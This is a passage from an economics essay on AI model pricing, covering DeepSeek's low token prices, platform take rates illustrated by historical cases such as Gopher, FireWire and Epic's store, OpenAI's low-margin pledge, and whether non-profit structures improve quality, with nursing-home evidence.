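Anthropic, by contrast, charged $25 for Claude Opus 5, the same as for Opus 4.8, and $50 for its more capable Fable 5. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company like DeepSeek, charged $15 for Kimi K3, more than twelve times DeepSeek's peak price for V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's low prices thus seem to have reduced the price of models that customers could easily replace, and to have had less effect on the price of the best ones.

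### Who uses the cheap models

Market share can mean a share of customers, tokens or revenue, and the share held by cheap models varies widely depending on the measure. If a cheap seller supplies 800 million tokens at 60 cents per million, it earns $480, while a premium seller that supplies 200 million at $25 per million earns $5,000. The cheap seller then has 80% of the tokens but only 9% of the revenue. Its share of customers may also be small if a few heavy users buy most of its tokens.

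Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Closed models, whose owners keep the trained parameters private, handled about 80% of the tokens despite costing about six times as much as open models on average. These figures imply that closed models collected about 96% of the revenue. The best open models typically caught up with the best closed ones within months, yet many customers kept paying for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and performed better. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

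That is striking because developers on OpenRouter can switch more easily than almost anyone. But benchmarks leave out things customers may value, such as reliability, support or a supplier their lawyers will accept, so some of the apparent waste may be sensible. Some is probably real waste, since only 47% of the 170 enterprises in a July 2026 survey that Franzen cites said they rigorously tracked the cost and return of their AI computing.

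*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. It found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability, that the most popular models changed often, and that no model led in every kind of work. Its early estimates put the short-run elasticity of demand just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10% price cut would raise use by about 11%, leaving revenue almost unchanged.

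Use of cheap models grew considerably in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Flash ranked first on OpenRouter in the last week of May, with 3.43 trillion tokens, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Chinese company MiniMax said, in remarks carried by Futu, that daily token use of its M2 models grew more than sixfold between December 2025 and February 2026. Both figures count tokens, and many of those come from agents, which reread the same material many times. But few of the American businesses in Ramp's payment data were using such models in September.

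None of these sources covers companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees describes some of that use. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the report found that startups and large companies alike are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk. Their list of adopters is good evidence that cheap models have spread beyond hobbyists, though it doesn't establish how much of its work each company does with them.

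Much of this adoption earns the developer nothing. DeepSeek's licence lets companies run its models on their own computers for free, so its business revenue must come from customers who buy tokens directly from it, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out.

### What the premium sellers earn

The companies that charge more have far higher revenue. OpenAI took in about $110 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Liang hoped for a few hundred million dollars from business customers in the whole year. If he meant $300 million, OpenAI collected that much in three days. Anthropic, which kept its prices high, also took in many times what Liang hoped for.

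OpenAI spent over $2 that quarter for every dollar it took in. Anthropic had positive cash flow in the first half of the year, which is some evidence that a company charging premium prices can cover its costs. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from a single half-year during a boom.

Cheap sellers have no better record. Huanqiu reports that Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan (a little over $100 million) in 2025 and a net loss of 4.7 billion yuan. Its research spending alone was more than four times its revenue. Liang estimated that DeepSeek would need about $1 billion a year to cover all its costs, including research. If he is right that doubling prices would nearly double revenue, restraint may have kept DeepSeek dependent on outside money.

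### When quality beats price, and when it doesn't

A model's price is often small next to the cost of its mistakes. A job that uses 100,000 output tokens would cost 6 cents on V4.1 Flash outside peak hours and $2.50 on Claude Opus 5, not counting input tokens. If the cheap model failed on 10% of such jobs and the expensive one on 5%, the expensive model would be worth the extra $2.44 whenever a failure cost more than about $49, which may be less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

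The calculation changes if a computer can check the result, because a failed attempt then only has to be run again. The cheap model needs 1.11 attempts on average, which cost about 7 cents in total. It should therefore win where mistakes are easy to catch, even if it makes more of them.

Fast improvement also helps premium sellers, but they have to keep improving to justify their higher prices. According to OpenAI, Luna matches models that were at the frontier a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. If competitors need six months to match a new model, a company with a major release every six months always has something nobody else sells, while a company with one release a year has it only half the time. A premium seller that slowed its research would soon have to compete on price, so slowing down could cost it more than a price cut.

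Shortages of computing power also favour high prices, because a seller with no spare chips cannot serve the customers that a low price attracts. DeepSeek had about 20,000 high-end chips in May, according to Liang, and most had only just arrived. Its peak-hour pricing suggests its chips were busy during the day. A company in that position can charge customers more or make them wait, which also burdens them.

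Price matters most when a cheap model is good enough and switching is easy. DeepSeek accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a developer may be able to try it by changing little more than a web address. The savings can be large for agents. In Franzen's example, an agent rereads 500,000 tokens of stored material in each of 100 requests, and the rereading costs 15 cents on V4.1 Flash outside peak hours and $25 on Claude Opus 5.

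Customers can also buy both cheap and expensive models. OpenAI suggests using Sol to plan software and Luna to write the well-specified parts. Most of the tokens would then go to Luna, the cheaper model, while much of the money would still go to Sol, which helps explain why the two measures differ.

### Is a low price restraint?

DeepSeek may earn a high margin despite its low prices. In early 2025, it published a theoretical calculation in which a day of R1 use brought in $562,027 in revenue and cost about $87,000 in computing. The profit was 545% of the computing cost, or nearly 85% of sales. The calculation leaves out research and salaries. Even so, a seller with a margin like that can charge low prices mainly because its costs are low.

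Whether a price shows restraint depends on what the seller could have charged. By Lerner's rule, a price of six times cost maximises profit if the elasticity of demand is 1.2. Liang believes demand barely responds to price, which would put DeepSeek's price far below the most profitable one. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above one, which would put it fairly close. Customers can also switch more over time than short-run estimates capture, so the most profitable price could even be lower than DeepSeek's.

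Open weights also limit what DeepSeek can charge, because anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to its models. Liang says his price leaves these hosts no profit because they cannot run the models as cheaply. If he charged 100 times his cost, he says, a host whose costs were 20 times his would undercut him. If he is right, he could not have doubled his price without losing customers to these hosts. He gave up the higher price when he published the model, and the low price may just be the best he could do afterwards.

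The hosts seem to be better at this than Liang thought. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a comparison of suppliers, lists Luminal at 54 cents per million output tokens and Fireworks AI at 66 cents at all hours, compared with DeepSeek's $1.20 at peak hours. DeepInfra charged 42 cents during a promotion. Some of these hosts may be losing money, but if they can sustain these prices, DeepSeek has little room to charge more and no longer controls its margin alone.

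### Charging less now to charge more later

A company may also accept low profits, or even losses, to win customers it can charge more later. Economists call this penetration pricing, or predatory pricing if the aim is to drive competitors out. Either way, the plan depends on recoupment, which means later gains have to cover the early losses.

Suppose a company loses $100 million by selling below cost for a year, and can then earn an extra $60 million a year until new competitors arrive. If they take two years to arrive and interest is 10%, the extra earnings are worth $104 million at the time of the loss, so the plan pays only if it has at least a 96% chance of working. If they take five years, the extra earnings are worth $227 million and a 44% chance is enough. American courts apply a similar test. Since *Brooke Group*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about cigarettes, a company that accuses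 a rival of predatory pricing has had to show that the price was below cost and that the rival was likely to recoup its losses.

Open weights make recoupment difficult, though the August increase might look like it. On 4 December 2026, the July version of V4 Flash cost 27 cents per million output tokens on OpenRouter, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). DeepSeek charged almost exactly that before the increase, and set a price of 66 cents for quiet hours afterwards. The tracker attributes the OpenRouter price to DeepSeek, but the price had moved between 18 and 30 cents in little more than a week, which looks more like competition between hosts than one company's price list.

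Publishing a model's weights is therefore a binding commitment, unlike promising low prices. DeepSeek can't take V4 Flash back, so nobody can charge much more for it than an efficient host spends to run it. But the commitment covers only models already published. A company could give away models until its rivals gave up, then keep the next one private. Liang says he expects to publish even his strongest models, but he hasn't committed to it.

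A closed seller is more likely to recoup what it gave up by charging low prices if customers build their work around its product. Several of the low prices in Franzen's list had an end date or were openly promotional. LongCat, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, cost $1.20 per million output tokens during a limited offer and $2.95 normally. Google's prices for two Gemini models ran only to the end of December 2026. Such offers may be just advertising, but they are no reason to expect margins to stay low permanently.

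### When somebody else pays

Some sellers can keep prices low for years because they have money from sources other than AI sales. Xiaomi and Meta had the lowest prices in Franzen's list, and both have large businesses outside AI. Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek as it grew, and he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into its 50-billion-yuan funding round in 2026. A rich owner lets a company charge less, whether out of restraint or to hurt competitors, and buyers can't tell which from the price alone.

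State support is harder to see. Liang told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent", in Momentum Works' translation. ChinaTalk doubts that he meant this literally, given the Communist Party's power over the company. Support could also come as cheap electricity or favourable access to chips, which would not appear in a price list.

A company may give models away because they help it sell something else. Suppose a customer will pay $10 for a model and the computing to run it. If a rival charges $6 for the model, a cloud company can charge at most $4 for the computing. If the cloud company publishes an equally good model for free, it can charge up to $10. It gives up money on the model but makes more overall, so it is not restraining its profits. It may still ruin a competitor that sells only models.

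DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern well, since it has no large cloud business to promote. Liang calls its sales a by-product of research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Whatever explains its pricing, DeepSeek is racing as fast as its chips allow. Liang wants to spend as much of the new money as possible on chips and said he would be delighted to spend it all in six months. He hopes to cut DeepSeek's lag behind American companies from a year or more to between three and six months. According to ChinaTalk, he never mentioned the dangers of AGI in the four hours.

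### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The price alone fits all these explanations, but they predict different things about a company's accounts and later behaviour:

| Reason for the low price | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Low costs | The margin is as high as rivals', and the price follows the company's costs |
| Price restraint | The company has spare capacity and could charge more without losing many customers, but doesn't |
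| Penetration or predatory pricing | The price starts below running cost and rises once customers are tied in or rivals have left |
| Subsidy | A parent or state covers losses year after year, or supplies chips or power below the market price |
| Selling something else | The company earns a high margin on a product that customers use with the model |

For DeepSeek, the evidence for low costs is the strongest, while the case for restraint rests mostly on Liang's statement about demand. The company prepared to go public in 2026, though ChinaTalk reports that Liang postponed the plan after the leak. A prospectus with audited costs would settle much of the question.

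An easier test will come when DeepSeek has more chips. If it raised prices in August because it lacked computing power, they should fall as Huawei's machines arrive, as the company predicted in April. If it keeps prices high despite having spare capacity, Liang will have started to take more profit.

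## Leaving value to the businesses that build on the product

Many of the businesses that buy tokens from DeepSeek or OpenAI use them to build their own products. How much value a supplier leaves these businesses affects how many of them build on its product. This matters most for a platform, such as an app store, through which other businesses reach users. The platform's take rate is the share of those businesses' sales that it keeps. A platform with a low take rate may attract enough businesses, and through them enough users, to beat one that takes more.

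### The take rate a lone platform would choose

Suppose an app store has no competitors and charges users nothing. Each user spends a little with every business in the store, so a business's sales are proportional to the number of users. Quadrupling the number of businesses only doubles the number of users. Some businesses can build an app more cheaply than others, so the number that join is proportional to what each would have left of its sales after paying the store.

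Let t be the take rate, N the number of businesses and U the number of users. Writing ∝ for "is proportional to", the assumptions are

N ∝ (1 − t)U and U ∝ √N

Together they give U ∝ (1 − t) and N ∝ (1 − t)². Total sales are proportional to N times U, so the platform's income is proportional to

t(1 − t)³

This is highest when t is 1/4. In the table, 100 is the level the store would reach if it took nothing, and income is on the same scale as sales.

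| Take rate | Businesses | Users | Total sales | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 81 | 90 | 73 | 7.3 |
| 25% | 56 | 75 | 42 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 49 | 70 | 34 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 13 | 6.3 |

If the number of users were fixed, the store would earn the most with a take rate of 50%. It charges 25% because when it loses businesses, it also loses users. That rate looks moderate, but it is not price restraint, because it is the one that earns the store the most. A rate of 10% would be restraint, since it reduces the store's income by almost a third.

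Many platforms charge both sides. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, worked out how a lone platform divides its charges between buyers and sellers. If p_B and p_S are the charges per transaction, c is the platform's cost, and η_B and η_S are the two sides' elasticities of demand, the most profitable charges satisfy

p_B + p_S − c = p_B/η_B = p_S/η_S

If the platform's cost is 10 cents and the elasticity of demand is 1 for buyers and 2 for sellers, the platform charges buyers 5 cents and sellers 10 cents. Charging either side one more cent would drive away 20% of that side, so the platform gains nothing by moving part of the charge from one side to the other.

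A platform that charges one side little may simply be charging the other side a lot. Rochet and Tirole observe that console makers sell hardware cheaply and earn their money from game developers, while owners of PC operating systems subsidise developers and charge users.

### When a lower rate tips the market

A market tips when one platform's lead attracts more businesses and users, which widens the lead until nearly everyone uses it. Suppose two new app stores open, one taking 25% and the other 10%, and each business can afford to build for only one. If businesses expect users to split evenly, they all choose the cheaper store, and users follow. That store earns 7.3. If both stores had charged 25%, each would have had an even chance of winning the whole market and could have expected to earn about 5.3. So the lower rate earns more, unless the rival matches it and the two undercut each other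 until neither earns much.

A store that already has the users is much harder to dislodge. A business keeps 75% of its sales revenue at the old store and 90% at the new one, so it gains by moving only if the new store has at least 45% of the users. Even if the new store charged nothing, it would need 43% of them.

A low rate has more effect when people use several platforms at once. Rochet and Tirole explain that if Visa lowers its charge to shops, a shop may be tempted to refuse the more expensive American Express card, provided that most customers who carry one already have a Visa card they can use instead.

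The venture investor Bill Gurley argued for low take rates in Above the Crowd's *A Rake Too Far* (2013). One of his examples is oDesk, a freelance marketplace that his firm backed. Its competitors took 30%, and oDesk cut its rate to 10%, which reduced its income to a third. By 2009 it had overtaken its nearest competitor. In the model above, the same cut would roughly double a lone platform's sales, but they would have to triple to make up for the cut. The remaining sales have to come from rivals or from faster growth.

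Gurley's other example of success is the hotel site Booking.com. It started with a 10% commission, when companies like Expedia could take well over 30%, and signed up nearly every small hotel in Europe. The low commission wasn't its only attraction, since it also gave hotels better cash-flow terms. Later, hotels could choose to pay a higher commission in return for better placement, and the average rate rose.

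Apple fits Gurley's argument poorly. He thought its 30% rate had pushed Amazon and Facebook toward Google's Android, but he conceded that the rate had worked for a very long time and had helped make Apple the world's most valuable company. He cited Facebook's software for Android phones as a warning to Apple, but that software soon flopped. Gurley, an investor, also chose which successful platforms to cite and did not count the low-rate platforms that failed.

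### The fear of being held up

A low take rate is less attractive to a business that suspects the rate won't last. Once the business has spent money building for a platform, the platform can raise its share or launch a competing product. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose an app costs $40 to build and brings in $100 of sales, and its maker could earn a profit of $20 elsewhere. If the maker trusts the platform, it will accept a take rate of up to 40%. But suppose the maker sees an even chance that the platform will raise the rate to 70% once the app exists. The maker would stay after the increase, because $30 is better than nothing, but it would have lost $10 overall. To offset this risk, the platform has to start at 10%, which gives the maker an even chance of gaining $50 or losing $10.

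If a platform never intended to raise its rate but can't prove that, it has to charge 10%. It could charge 40% if the businesses building on it believed its promise not to raise the rate.

### Gopher and the World Wide Web

Hold-up worried developers in 1993, when the University of Minnesota decided to charge for Gopher, a system for finding documents across the internet through simple menus. Gopher was then much more popular than the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had developed at the physics laboratory CERN.

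In February, Johnson (1993) accepted in *gopher licensing* that the university should recover its costs from commercial users, but he worried that its terms were vague. He would look for an alternative and stop contributing if the university claimed to own the protocol, the rules by which Gopher programs communicate. The Minnesota team answered that it wanted money only for commercial use of its own code, and that anyone could write a separate version. Edward Vielmetti of the internet company Msen was still hesitant to build services on the planned upgrade, Gopher+, and asked whether he would have to buy back code he had contributed himself.

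By March, the terms included $5,000 a year and 7.5% of gross receipts, according to Franks (1993) in *FYI*. A journal that took in $20,000 a year would have owed $6,500. Franks thought scholarly journals could not afford the fees and called them a golden opportunity for the Web. On 30 April, CERN put the Web in the public domain.

Gopher kept growing for a while. Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* reports that its traffic grew by 997% in 1993, while Web traffic grew by 341,634% from almost nothing. The Web pulled ahead around the middle of 1994, and Gopher traffic began to fall within months. Lee warns that these figures overstate the Web's use, because a Web page usually contains more separate files.

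Besides the fees, Gopher faced competition from Mosaic, a Web browser released in early 1993 that displayed pictures within the text. In 1994, computers began to come with modems fast enough to make those pictures bearable, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016). Levine (2016), in *How Gopher Nearly Won the Internet*, thinks the Web would have won even without the fees because it was general enough to absorb what Gopher did. Berners-Lee, whom Lee quotes, gave more weight to rumours about licensing. The fees, Mosaic and CERN's decision came within a few months of one another, so the traffic figures don't show how much each mattered. But Gopher needed volunteers' help to catch up with Mosaic, and the dispute over fees drove some of them away.

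The university had a reason to charge for Gopher. The team never had more than six developers, who also had to answer the computer help line, and they told users that budgets were being slashed. The Web could be free because CERN and other public institutions paid for its early development.

### FireWire and USB

In January 1999, Apple was asking $1 for each FireWire port, a fast connection for disk drives and video cameras. The Register (1999) expected the fee to make little difference to an $800 drive, but warned that Apple might have a problem if a free alternative appeared.

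Intel was already letting computer makers use USB without paying royalties, according to *FireWire vs. USB; Apple and Intel Play Hardball* (Jones, 2002). The original USB was far too slow to compete with FireWire for disk drives or video, but by November 1999 Intel was backing USB 2.0, which was meant to be slightly faster than FireWire.

Apple's fee had meanwhile driven away some members of FireWire's trade association, according to StorageNewsletter's *History (1999): Apple Demands Royalties for IEEE 1394 or FireWire* (2022). Apple and ten other companies then offered a joint licence at 25 cents per system, regardless of the number of ports.

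A drive maker could easily pass a $1 fee on to its customers. But Intel was deciding whether to put FireWire in the chip sets of ordinary PCs, where $1 on each of 100 million machines would be $100 million a year. Slater (1999), however, lists other reasons Intel decided against FireWire. PC makers did not want to pay for a second interface when USB was already everywhere. Intel had far more influence over USB than over FireWire, which a slow standards committee controlled. USB also kept the PC at the centre, whereas FireWire devices could communicate without one.

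Intel did not return to FireWire after the price cut, which suggests that the fee was not its only concern. Intel may also have learned from Apple's first demand that the terms could change. FireWire remained the standard connection for digital camcorders, where USB 2.0 was not yet a threat.

### VHS and Betamax

JVC, the Japanese company behind the VHS video recorder, gave its partners part of the business and some control over the design. Sony released Betamax in 1975, a year before VHS, and the two machines were close in cost and performance. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) attributes VHS's win largely to how each company treated potential allies. When Hitachi asked to license Betamax in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still improving the machine. Sony was also reluctant to make recorders for other companies to sell under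 their own names. JVC supplied such recorders to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and let its partners help improve VHS.

VHS accounted for 60% of combined VHS and Betamax production in 1978 and 80% in 1984. Rental shops stocked more VHS tapes, which gave people another reason to buy a VHS machine. But the lead may have been reversible. In simulations of the American market, *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (Park, 2004) found no critical mass beyond which a format was certain to win.

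VHS also had advantages unrelated to JVC's generosity. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS machine for two. Matsushita, JVC's parent company, raised this to four hours after the American company RCA asked for a machine that could record a football game. In 1978 Matsushita had more than half of the capacity to make VHS and Betamax recorders, and it sold VHS machines to RCA for $100 less than Zenith was paying Sony for Betamax ones. As a Matsushita subsidiary, JVC could probably have counted on some of this help even if it had been less generous.

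JVC's share of the two formats' recorder production fell from 19% in 1978 to about 17% in 1984, but the market grew so much that the company's output rose from about 280,000 machines to 5 million. JVC's format won, but a teaching case from NYU Stern concludes that sharing the technology kept the company from earning much on its investment.

### Taobao's success and Epic's failure

Alibaba opened Taobao, an online marketplace, in May 2003. That year eBay completed its purchase of EachNet, then the leading Chinese auction site. eBay charged sellers, while Taobao let them trade for free for three years and then extended the offer. By the end of 2006, Taobao had most of the market and eBay had handed its Chinese business to a joint venture with a local partner. Above the Crowd later called this perhaps the most amazing case of a low price defeating a marketplace leader.

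Taobao also understood Chinese customers better. Buyers could chat with sellers and haggle, and its Alipay service held buyers' money until the goods arrived. eBay moved EachNet's users to its international system, which many of them disliked. Timing also helped Taobao, because online shopping in China was growing so fast that most future customers had not yet chosen a site. Taobao later earned a great deal by selling advertising to its merchants, so the income it gave up by offering a free service was only a temporary sacrifice.

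Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, tried something similar with PC games in December 2018. Its store took 12% of sales, compared with the standard 30% at Steam, the dominant store. On a $60 game, the developer kept $52.80 at Epic and $42 at Steam. Days before Epic's store opened, Steam had cut its rate to 25% on a game's sales above $10 million and 20% above $50 million, so large developers had less to gain by leaving.

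Epic also paid for exclusive games and gave others away. Yet Steam remained much larger, and Epic's store lost hundreds of millions of dollars in its early years, according to court papers from the company's lawsuit against Apple.

At these standard rates, a developer choosing one store would earn more at Epic only if it sold at least 80% as many copies there as it would on Steam. Few could expect that, because players already had their games and friends on Steam. Developers could sell in both stores, but then players had no need to switch. A developer could have charged $47.73 at Epic and kept $42, the same as from a $60 sale on Steam, but most charged the same price in both stores, so players saved nothing.

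Epic's product was also weaker. The store launched without basic features such as a shopping cart, and its exclusive deals annoyed many players. A stronger store with the same 12% rate might have done better, so Epic's failure doesn't prove that low take rates can't work against an established platform. But Epic offered the savings to developers, although it needed players to switch stores.

### OpenAI's low-margin promise

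At Stripe's conference on 29 April 2026, an interviewer asked Altman about the fear that AI labs will absorb the businesses built on their models. According to Stripe's transcript, he replied, "I think some of them do want that. We don't." He did not name the rivals he meant. He wanted OpenAI to resemble Stripe, a payments company that earns more when its customers do. In the same answer, he said he would be happy with a "forever-low-margin" business.

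Altman added that he didn't yet know exactly how to build such a business. He also expected high margins to be hard to earn in AI, because smarter AI makes it easier to switch suppliers. If he is right, competition would keep margins low, and OpenAI would not be giving up much. He also had a reason to be reassuring, since Stripe's customers include many companies that might build on OpenAI's models.

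Thin margins may not cover OpenAI's infrastructure costs. The company has committed to buying $600 billion of data-centre capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic opportunity* (2026). Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* covers the whole industry, which may invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back in five years at a net margin of 5%, AI companies would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

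Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of tokens toward the cost of producing them. They say several companies make similar models at similar costs, customers can switch easily, and the current shortage of computing power is probably temporary. Railways, telecoms and airlines created enormous value and kept little of it. Business software, by contrast, has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades because customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that the labs' best hope of lasting profits is to move "up the stack", from selling models to selling the products and services built on them.

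Others disagree about where the profits will end up. Narayanan and Kapur cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects scarce computing power to keep the labs' margins high. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the thin profits of railways and telecoms mainly to regulation. If he is right, those industries are a weaker guide to AI.

### Moving into customers' markets

The labs have already started selling applications and services as well as models. OpenAI gets most of its revenue from ChatGPT, not from selling model access to developers, and offers a version that can draw on a company's own information. Anthropic sells the coding tool Claude Code, has a partnership with the consulting firm PwC, and in June 2026 launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first major release designed to work like a digital employee. Google includes its Gemini models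 in the office software that many businesses already use. Labs have also entered the consulting business by sending engineers to redesign how customers work.

Altman's plans fit this pattern. In the Stripe conversation, he said he wanted Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to cover "all the work you do in front of a computer", and he thought it was about 10% of the way there for work other than coding. He may have meant only that OpenAI would not try to take over whole industries, but Codex could still compete with a start-up that sells an AI tool for spreadsheets.

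A low margin on tokens can even make a lab more eager to compete with its customers. Suppose an app sells for $20 a month per user, its tokens cost the lab $5 to supply, and the other costs are $2. If the lab sells the tokens to the app's developer for $15, the lab earns $10 and the developer earns $3. If the lab won the user for its own app at the same price, it would earn $13, a gain of $3. But if the lab sells the tokens for $5.50, it earns only 50 cents and the developer earns $12.50, so winning the user would raise the lab's profit by $12.50.

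The low token price helps the developer defend itself, because it could match the price of the lab's app down to $7.50, compared with $17 when tokens are expensive. But a promise of low margins would be more valuable to developers if the lab also promised to stay out of their markets, which is called scope restraint.

Developers currently have some protection against hold-up because they can switch to another model if a lab raises its price. Open-weight models offer more protection, since a company can run them without depending on a lab that may become its competitor. This may be one reason the maker of Cursor, which competes with Codex and Claude Code, uses Chinese open models.

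Switching is harder for a business that uses a lab's finished products. Over time, the product accumulates the business's documents, instructions and working habits. Narayanan and Kapur warn that a digital worker used by every team could become an employee the business effectively cannot fire. But they doubt that all these forms of lock-in will last. Other companies' software holds much of the data, and experienced buyers will demand the right to move it. OpenAI's attempt to build a marketplace, the GPT store, was unsuccessful.

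Unlike CERN's release of the Web, Altman's remarks are not binding. OpenAI could make them more believable by signing long contracts that cap its prices and guarantee outside businesses access to new models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, predicts that labs will instead let their sales to developers decline to protect their more profitable products. A good test of who is right would be whether developers continue to get OpenAI's best models as early as its own apps do.

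## Legal limits on profit: trust, staff and capital

Unlike Altman's remark about low margins, a profit limit written into a company's legal structure is hard to undo, so customers may trust the company more and staff may accept less pay. But investors may take their money elsewhere. OpenAI is the main example in AI. It began as a non-profit, capped its investors' returns in 2019 and dropped the cap in 2025.

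### Why buyers might pay more

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that non-profits do well where buyers can't check what they are paying for. Someone who pays a charity to feed people abroad, for example, never sees the meals. A non-profit may earn a surplus but can't distribute it to the people who control the organization, so they gain less by skimping.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, showed that even a completely selfish founder might choose this restriction. In their model, the buyer pays before the seller chooses the quality, which no court can verify. The owner of an ordinary company takes the surplus as cash, but the founder of a non-profit can spend it only on perks such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less to the founder than cash.

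Suppose that cutting quality saves the seller $10 but costs the seller $7 in conscience or reputation and the buyer $15. An ordinary owner cuts quality and gains $3. An owner who values each dollar of surplus at 60 cents would gain $6 and lose $7, so they keep quality high. Buyers who understand this will pay this owner $15 more.

Let M be the seller's margin at the low-quality price before any cut. The ordinary owner ends up with M + 10 − 7, or M + 3. The owner with the profit limit gets 0.6(M + 15), so the limit is the better choice when

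0.6(M + 15) > M + 3

This holds when M is below 15.

| M | Ordinary owner's gain | Gain with the profit limit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $8 | $12 |
| $15 | $18 | $18 |
| $30 | $33 | $27 |

The limit therefore helps a founder whose profits would be small anyway. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that leading AI companies will limit their profits voluntarily.

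A limit can also be too strict. If the owner valued each dollar of surplus at 30 cents, the founder would gain from the limit only when M was below about $2. At 69 cents, the owner would still keep quality high, and the founder would gain from the limit up to an M of almost $24. The founder does best with the loosest limit that still removes the incentive to cut quality.

A cap on investors' total returns works differently, because investors keep every extra dollar until they reach the cap. If the cap is 100 times their investment and their returns are still far below it, they gain as much from cutting quality as the owners of any other company, so the cap gives customers little reason to trust the company's current product.

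Customers also have to believe that the limit will last. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that the limit fails as a commitment if the founder can collect the customers' money, convert to an ordinary company and keep the profit. If buyers in the example thought there was a 50% chance of this, they would pay only $7.50 extra, and the limit would be worthwhile only when M was below $3.75.

Buyers often have other protection. Diamond sellers don't need to be non-profits, because the Gemological Institute of America, a non-profit, can certify their stones. Businesses can test an AI model on their own work and switch if it disappoints them. But they can't easily check whether the developer skipped safety tests or misused their data, so a profit limit could be more valuable as protection against those risks.

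*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the whole argument because low quality takes less effort as well as less money, and the manager of a non-profit can enjoy the extra leisure. If cutting quality in the example also saved the manager work worth $2, the gain would be $8 and the manager would cut it. The article adds that the non-profit form is a poor signal of honesty, because adopting it costs dishonest, inefficient providers even less than it costs honest ones.

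Some companies also pursue a social purpose without a profit limit. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) cites Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that helped expand access to capital in developing countries. These examples suggest that a profit limit isn't always necessary, though they don't show that it makes no difference.

### Better care without a bigger market share

Nursing homes are a good test of the theory because residents are often too frail to complain or move. Glaeser and Shleifer cite earlier work that found for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm.

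For-profit homes also employ fewer nurses. *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* (Miller, Simpson and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,510 American homes using 2018 and 2019 data. Non-profits provided 4.03 hours of nursing per resident per day and for-profits 3.62, a difference of about 25 minutes. These are simple averages, but other research has found similar differences. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of 82 studies in which non-profits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff and fewer pressure ulcers. In 40 of the studies, all statistically significant measures favoured non-profits; in three, they all favoured for-profits.

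*Effect of Nursing Home Ownership on the Quality of Post-Acute Care* (Grabowski, Feng and colleagues, 2013) uses patients' distance from nursing homes to correct for the possibility that non-profit homes attract healthier people. People tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one is a non-profit should have little to do with how ill they are. After this correction, patients in non-profit homes went back to hospital less often within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning.

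*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) compared residents with similar health and backgrounds among 205,079 Australians. In the first year, the risk of death was 13% higher in for-profit homes than in non-profit ones in cities, and 17% higher in the regions just outside them. There was no clear difference in remote areas, and hospital admissions were similar everywhere. However, in the regions just outside cities, the risk of death was also 20% higher in government homes than in non-profit ones, although government homes have no shareholders to pay. Therefore, either profit is only part of the explanation, or the comparison missed some differences between residents.

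Stronger profit incentives may do more harm. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) estimated that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patient mortality by 11%, after correcting for which patients went to which homes. Lower nurse staffing helped explain the increase.

Overall, the evidence that non-profits provide better care is fairly strong, but they have not taken over the market. For-profits made up 74% of the homes in Miller and colleagues' sample and non-profits 18%. In the United Kingdom, the for-profit share of beds rose from 74% in 2007 to 78% in 2012, according to Ronald and colleagues.

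One reason may be that the model depends on non-profits charging more for better care, which American ones often can't do. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, covers about two thirds of residents at rates set under state rules. Homes with higher rates had more staff, regardless of who owned them. Those with the highest rates provided 4.19 hours of nursing a day and those with the lowest 3.43, a wider gap than the one between non-profits and for-profits.

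Prices differ more in Germany. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015) found in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* that for-profit homes charged about 10% less than non-profits and provided lower quality in five of six categories. This fits the model, but it also means for-profits can compete for families looking for a cheaper home.

### Vanguard's fifty years of low fees

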